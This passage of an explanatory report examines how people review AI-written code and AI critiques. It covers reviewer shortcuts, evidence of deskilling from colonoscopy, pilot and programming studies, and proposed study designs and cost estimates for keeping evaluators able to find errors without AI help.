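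He and colleagues also caution that the company may have applied the AI label mostly to safer changes, and that neither measure captures outages or code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is even less informative, because a lenient review approves more. They reasonably interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were also no less likely to get a human review, and drew about 9% more human comments. So reviewers had too much code of every kind, and did not go easier on AI-written code.

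The AI reviewers may also have caught the flaws that people stopped catching. If so, the code's quality held up, but the revert rate still wouldn't show that human review did. To find out whether it did, the company would have to plant known flaws or have people review a random sample of merged code without the AI's comments.

Evidence from other organisations' records is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI and finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests made jointly by people and AI were closed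 without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. These results don't establish how carefully people reviewed the code, because agents' pull requests may have been merged faster because the changes were simpler and drawn more comments because the code was worse.

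### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks on their own. Most had at least seven years' experience. The researchers identified four shortcuts that these developers took when reviewing an agent's code if there was too much to read.

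Some developers reviewed the agent's plan closely and then assumed that the code followed it. For the payments function, the plan might correctly specify "the average for the requested month and year", and a reviewer who read only the plan would miss that the code ignores the year.

Many developers relied on tests because test results are quicker to read than code. One argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all, as long as a person took full responsibility for the tests. That condition matters because if the same AI writes the code and the tests, one misreading of the request can end up in both, and the code will pass despite the mistake.

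Others skimmed the code, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked the agent to draw. A summary is much like a critique that lists no flaws, since it draws the reviewer's attention to what the agent did and away from what the agent left out.

Developers also deferred when they lacked expertise. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". He reviewed the code carefully but did not know enough to recognise a mistake. Another gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but less than it seems, because different models often make the same errors.

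Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can check. The developers used them selectively. Some let agents run freely on prototypes but read every line of code that other systems depended on. Developers also had to repeat reviews, because an agent asked to fix one problem might change other parts of the code.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews show that skilled people take these shortcuts, but not how often they do or how many flaws they miss as a result. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and shortcuts are probably riskier on large ones.

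### A review procedure

In Tufano and colleagues' study, reviewers without AI help needed about 42 minutes to review a program of 75 to 528 lines. A team that receives three times as much code can't review all of it this way, so it has to choose which changes to review closely. The following procedure is for the changes that matter most. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Decide in advance which changes a person must review in full, for example those that handle money, passwords or data from outside users. He and colleagues recommend deciding which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer read. This is sensible advice but untested.

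2. Before opening the code or any AI comments, list what the request requires and write a test for each item, including awkward cases. For the payments function, these would be an empty month and the same month in two different years. The closest evidence comes from the trial of debt-collection cases, which couldn't isolate the effect of its form.

3. Read the code and record the flaws before looking at the AI's comments. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order but did not test it. In other tasks the results of judging first are mixed, but it does leave a record of what the reviewer found alone.

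4. Check each AI comment by trying to make the code fail in the way it describes, and write a short reason for accepting or rejecting it. Requiring reasons has the best support of any step here, from the trial with students' research proposals, although nobody in that trial could run anything to check.

5. Hide the comments and go back to the parts of the code that have none. This follows from the signs of narrowing in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, but it is untested. Security questions deserve a separate pass, because ordinary tests seldom reveal security flaws. Someone who knows the language should do it.

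6. When the AI revises the code, compare the new version with the old one and run every test again. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to review the whole code after each revision. A line-by-line comparison would take less time, but it may miss a change that breaks something elsewhere.

7. Check the reviewers as well as the code. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors and giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss too many. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer as the changes get more complex. These are proposals, not tested remedies, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know that their manager is timing them can also leave the code open on the screen without reading it.

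## Keeping evaluators able to find errors unaided

Blind second ratings, unaided first judgements and reading the code before the comments all depend on evaluators still being able to find flaws on their own. Evaluators may lose that ability after months of working with an AI critic, or never develop it if they started with one.

### Deference, lost skill and skill never learned

Suppose an evaluator misses the mixed-up years in the payments function while the critique is on her screen. If she still has the skill and was only deferring to the critic, she would find the flaw once the developer hid the critique. If she has lost the skill, hiding the critique won't help until she has practised again. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decline of an acquired competence because automation leaves people less independent practice.

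She may also never have learned to check dates, because she has had the AI critic since her first day. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named for this case, in which a novice never becomes good at a task. She needs to be taught, because more practice at what she already does won't teach her to check dates.

A single unaided test can't distinguish the last two cases. If she finds 40% of flaws alone, she may have fallen from 60% or never got above 40%, so the developer needs a score from before she had the critic. Records of ordinary work can't replace that score. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI at work mostly show people using skills they already have, and seldom show whether newcomers are developing them. A team's labels could stay good for years because of the critic while its new evaluators learned very little.

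### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The centres then used it or not depending on the date, so the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it.

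The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

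The main reason for doubt is that the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the median age of the unaided patients fell from 62 to 59. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The analysis adjusted for age using only these two groups, so it could miss age differences within each group. On the other hand, the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often.

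Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had the tool, although an earlier trial had found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find or the doctors had become worse at the task even with help, and the study doesn't show which. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so if the doctors missed more adenomas, the extra ones they missed were probably less dangerous.

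When the study came out, Budzyń and Romańczyk told a reporter that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to The Hospitalist. They were more cautious in reply to published letters, where they and a co-author described the study as a way of generating hypotheses. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors with a reliable tool practise detection less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure whether the doctors improved at anything else, so the suggestion remains untested.

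*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct study of clinicians' unaided skill after exposure to AI. A larger one has since appeared, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

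| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. But the experienced doctors gained nothing from the tool, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study had no comparison group that never used AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between.

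Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The decline may therefore come from a habit of searching less that wears off once doctors stop using the tool. That would matter to a developer who hides the critique on a random sample of outputs to measure how well evaluators find errors alone. If evaluators search those outputs less carefully because they are used to having critiques, the developer will underestimate their unaided ability and overestimate how much critiques help. Budzyń and colleagues make the same point about trials of AI in colonoscopy, where doctors in the unaided group often use the tool on other patients.

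### What airline pilots keep and what they forget

Pilots have worked with automation for decades, and most learned to fly without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their physical control of the aircraft had held up reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids turned off.

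The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks that the flight computer normally handles, which were working out where they were, consulting a chart and deciding what came next. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant navigation error. All but one could still tune the radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten the procedure. They made errors because they didn't check the chart and their position at the right moments.

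The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. Nearly every pilot said something was wrong, but around a third didn't compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones. Twelve of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had made no comparison.

An evaluator's work is more like the navigation than the steering. She has to remember which of the user's requirements she has checked and decide what to check next, and a critique does much of this for her. She might still read code fluently long after she has stopped searching it systematically, and might notice an odd line without following it up. Nobody has tested this analogy on evaluators.

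Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group, so they couldn't measure a decline directly. But all 16 pilots reported thorough early training in this kind of navigation, and none had practised it recently. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment that supports their reading. Researchers trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months, and found that their physical skills lasted while their memory for procedures and awareness of position deteriorated.

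The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others. Sixteen pilots are too few to reveal a moderate benefit, but Casner and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the training covers only a few familiar failures. A developer who uses the same three kinds of planted flaw every month could run into the same problem.

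The pilots whose thoughts more often drifted from the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Following along while the automation works may therefore preserve some skill, though weaker pilots may also be more easily distracted.

### Learning a task with the assistant already there

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment at Anthropic on people learning a new skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A random half had access to a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

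The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15%, although the paper reports it as 17%. They also weren't significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill closest to an evaluator's work. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

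Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half of them reported at least seven years of coding experience. At every level of experience, programmers with the assistant scored lower than those without it. An experienced Python evaluator who starts judging code in another language with help from an AI critic could be in the same position as a beginner.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people had it write everything and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, averaged 24% and took the longest. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%, in about the same time as the slower of the groups that let it write code. Two had it generate the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86%. The groups are tiny, and people chose their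 own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment provides no evidence about what people remember months later. The experiment also tested AI help with writing code, not AI critiques. Critiques might do more harm, because they point out errors that evaluators would otherwise learn to find, or less harm, because explanations of real flaws could teach evaluators what to look for.

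Gains made with AI can also disappear when people stop using it. Shen and Tamkin describe an earlier study in which consultants without technical training did better at data science with AI but were no better afterwards without it, so they had not acquired the skill themselves. Similarly, most of the junior developers interviewed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that they learned less deeply with AI than they would have from reading and from trial and error, but they could not know how much they would have learned without it.

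### Reliance that outlasts its reasons

People can also defer more to a system as they use it, even while their unaided ability stays the same. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbot help that gave people instructions, answers, or both. In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

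The assistant made the errors, so this finding concerns reliance carried over from earlier work and doesn't show that people had become worse at doing the task alone. An evaluator with this reliance would pass an unaided test and still miss the mixed-up years the next day with a critique in front of her. Showing quotations without a verdict may be less likely to build this reliance, but Spatola didn't test critiques.

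### Practice can also raise unaided accuracy

Working with AI doesn't always make people worse at working without it. The fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's experiments became more accurate unaided between two waves of the work. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after their hospital introduced it. The doctors who already detected the most learned faster. As in the Norwegian trial, ordinary experience could have hidden some harm, in this case over three years.

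Skill probably depends on whether people keep searching for themselves and find out what they missed. The Polish doctors searched unaided on nearly half of their examinations, but a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. If their decline was real, working unaided without feedback didn't prevent it.

None of these studies followed paid evaluators of AI outputs over months. The closest evidence comes from doctors, pilots and programmers, so a developer who wants to know how a critic affects its own evaluators would have to measure it.

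### A study of evaluators over seven months

The developer first has every evaluator judge a set of outputs with known flaws, without AI help. It then gives the AI critic to a randomly chosen half of the team. Both groups repeat the unaided test after three months and after six. The developer then withdraws the critic for a month and retests everyone after one week and at the end of the month. If it then gives the critic to the second group, nobody is permanently denied it, and the developer can check whether the result repeats in that group.

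| What happens in the group with the critic | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They miss flaws when a critique is on the screen, but match the comparison group on unaided tests | Deference in the moment |
| Their unaided scores fall, then recover within a week of losing the critic | A habit of searching less |
| Their unaided scores fall and recover slowly or not at all | Lost skill |
| New evaluators' unaided scores rise less than those of new evaluators in the comparison group | Skill never acquired |

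The comparison group matters because scores can change for reasons unrelated to the AI critiques, such as practice or weaker evaluators leaving. The developer should take the test outputs from a fixed collection, divide them into sets of equal difficulty, and give the sets to different evaluators in different orders. If it used the policy's latest outputs instead, scores could fall because the flaws had become harder to find, which would look like a decline in the evaluators' skill.

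The unaided tests are also practice, so they could prevent the loss of skill they are meant to detect. Some evaluators who use the critic should therefore take only the first test and the one at six months. If they do worse than colleagues who also took the test in between, occasional unaided sessions help preserve the skill.

Evaluators may also use AI in the tests without permission. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter instructions. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A developer could run the tests on a machine with no access to other tools.

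The study would need many evaluators. Suppose unaided evaluators find 60% of flaws and the developer wants to detect a fall to 50%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a sample of 385 flawed outputs per group. If each evaluator judges 20 of them per test and the correlation between her judgements is 0.1, each group needs about 1,120 judgements, and therefore 56 evaluators. Comparing each evaluator with her own first score would reduce that number somewhat. A team of 20, split into two groups, could reliably detect only a fall of about 23 points, so smaller developers would have to pool their results.

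### What prevention costs

The simplest way to preserve the skill is to keep some outputs free of critiques. Suppose that an evaluator takes 5 minutes per output with a critique and 10 without. At 1,000 outputs, the critic brings her total to 5,000 minutes. If she judges 100 of them unaided, she needs 900 × 5 + 100 × 10 = 5,500 minutes, or 10% more. In general:

extra time = share judged unaided × (unaided minutes / assisted minutes − 1)

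If unaided judgements took 15 minutes, the extra time would be 20%. If critiques saved no time, as seemed to be the case in the code reviews Tufano and colleagues studied, there would be no extra time.

The unaided judgements can also be used as labels. At the rates in the earlier hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, evaluators who judged 100 answers alone would find about two more of the flaws the critic missed than they would with critiques, but would get about four more labels wrong overall.

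Rotation gives the same practice in one block, such as a week without the critic. If the evaluator spends one week in ten this way, that is 10% of her time, but she works at half speed without the critic, so she judges only about 5% of her outputs unaided. To reach 10%, she would have to spend about 18% of her time without the critic, or roughly one week in every five and a half. A continuous block may break the habit of searching less, if there is one, which scattered unaided outputs may not do. But this schedule leaves more than a month without practice between blocks.

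Feedback on planted errors takes less time. The items with planted errors that a developer uses to measure deference can also serve as training if evaluators find out afterwards which flaws they missed. Suppose the developer adds 20 outputs with misleading critiques to each evaluator's 1,000. Each evaluator spends 100 minutes judging those 20 and perhaps 40 reading the feedback. If an expert takes half an hour to prepare each item and 20 evaluators share the set, preparation adds another 30 minutes per evaluator.

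| Measure | Extra time per 1,000 outputs | What the evaluator practises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs without a critique, mixed in | 500 minutes (10%) | Searching a whole output alone | She may search them as she searches the rest |
| 100 outputs without a critique, in one block | 500 minutes (10%) | Searching a whole output alone | Long gaps between blocks |
| 20 planted errors with feedback | 170 minutes (about 3%) | Noticing when the critic is wrong | Covers only flaws the developer knows about |

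Feedback on planted errors takes the least extra work, but it trains evaluators to supervise a critic, which is a different skill from working without one. A sensible combination would be to include ten outputs with known flaws in the 100 that the evaluator reviews unaided, then show her what she missed. This would mostly add to the expert's time, plus a few minutes of reading for the evaluator, and the developer would get ten fewer new labels. No study has compared these options on evaluators, and the 10% share is a guess.

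If the developer counts only the errors that people catch, the case for spending this extra time weakens as the critic improves. In the example above, evaluators spend 500 extra minutes to catch about two more of the flaws that the critic missed, or around four hours per flaw. If the critic missed a tenth as many flaws, each catch would take about 40 hours. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly warns that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI makes fewer errors, and recommends that people decide when to trust the AI instead of checking everything.

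A developer with a strong critic could have a few evaluators do all the unaided judging. If a team of ten judges 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them unaided, two members could do all 1,000 at the same total cost. Those two would become well-practised auditors, whereas an even split would give all ten only a little practice. The other eight would probably lose some skill, which is acceptable only if nobody counts their labels as an independent check on the critic.

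New evaluators need a separate arrangement because they have not yet learned to find errors unaided. The developer could have them judge their first 200 outputs without the critic, with feedback, and introduce the critic once their detection rate stops rising. At five extra minutes per output, this adds a one-time total of about 17 hours per person.
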